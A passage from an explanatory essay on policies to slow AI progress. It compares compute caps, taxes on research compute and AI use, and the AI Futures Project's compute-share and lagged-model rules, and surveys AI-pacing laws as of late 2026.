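Most research compute goes on experiments, so capping only training runs would leave most of the search for better algorithms unrestricted. Calero wants the caps for dangers that might appear suddenly, such as loss of control, and the tax for harms that grow gradually. Regulators could raise a company's cap if the company showed it could manage faster progress safely.

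In the earlier example of the software loop with r = 1.25, infinitely many doublings fit into just under eight years. Halving the research chips would stretch that to just under sixteen years if research slowed in proportion, though a company with enough human researchers might slow less. The loop would still speed up, so a constant cap would delay the outcome without changing it. Robot factories could keep multiplying throughout, as they do in Plan A.

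Calero prefers a long, adjustable slowdown to a short pause because chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops. If each year the number of chips doubles and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, then after a six-month pause a company could do the equivalent of 2.2 times as much training as before, and AI would quickly catch up on much of the lost progress. Calero wants the extra time to come when AI is close to being dangerous, since safety researchers would learn the most then. That requires knowing roughly when this will be, which he admits is uncertain.

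To address unemployment, he proposes a separate tax on the use of AI, with higher rates for more capable systems because he assumes that powerful AI is more likely to replace workers than help them. If job losses turned out to depend on how much companies used AI, regardless of its capability, he would tax all use equally. If AI caused no job losses, he would drop the tax.

Open-weight models limit how high this tax could go. If a company could run an equally good open model for 30% more than the untaxed price of the service, any tax above 30% would make it switch. The tax would then do little to slow automation or growth.

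### Ways around a limit on research

Research compute is harder to measure than robots. A company might label its experiments as customer service, split itself into several firms, or pay an outside firm to generate training data. Calero would count all spending on compute that benefits the company's research. Regulators could also subtract the compute that serves customers from the company's total and compare the remainder with the research compute it reports. A large training run would be harder to disguise, which is another reason for capping training runs separately.

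A cap on each company mostly affects the leaders, so their rivals would catch up. The tax lets the companies willing to pay the most continue, and if AI research became self-accelerating, those might be the companies creating the most danger.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would instead limit the share of compute that AI companies use to make AI more capable. One version requires companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Auditors with access to the companies' internal systems would check these shares, and the companies could not train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data.

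Splitting up would not help a company here, because each part would face the same shares. But research could still grow under a fixed share. If a company doubled its chips every year, its 5% would be 32 times as much compute after five years, whereas Calero's cap would stay the same until regulators raised it.

The AI Futures Project notes that a constant share gains most of its extra time early, when AI is less dangerous. It therefore suggests another rule, under which companies could do their research only with AI trained at least nine months earlier. The faster AI improved, the further the permitted systems would lag behind the newest ones, so this rule would slow progress most when progress was fastest.

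### Laws by the end of 2026

No country is publicly known to have passed a law by December 2026 that taxes or caps robots, tokens or research compute in order to slow growth. EU lawmakers considered taxing robot owners to pay for retraining, but the proposal failed in February 2017, according to Bradford, a writer for The American Genius.

The American executive order of June 2026 asks AI companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. GeekWire reports that the order rules out making this a licensing requirement, so it can't limit AI progress. Gates says he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide but doesn't expect one.

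Public worry might change this. Pew Research found in August that 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. But Gates calls his tax proposal a bigger change to the tax system than any in his lifetime, at a time when politics is more polarised than ever.

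Smaller countries that acted first might face American pressure. When European governments taxed digital services, the US threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries could tax tokens together, just as the EU passed its AI and privacy laws despite American opposition.

Etzioni thinks Congress could equalise taxes on workers and machines in its next session, but equal taxes would hardly slow an industrial explosion once robots cost far less than workers.
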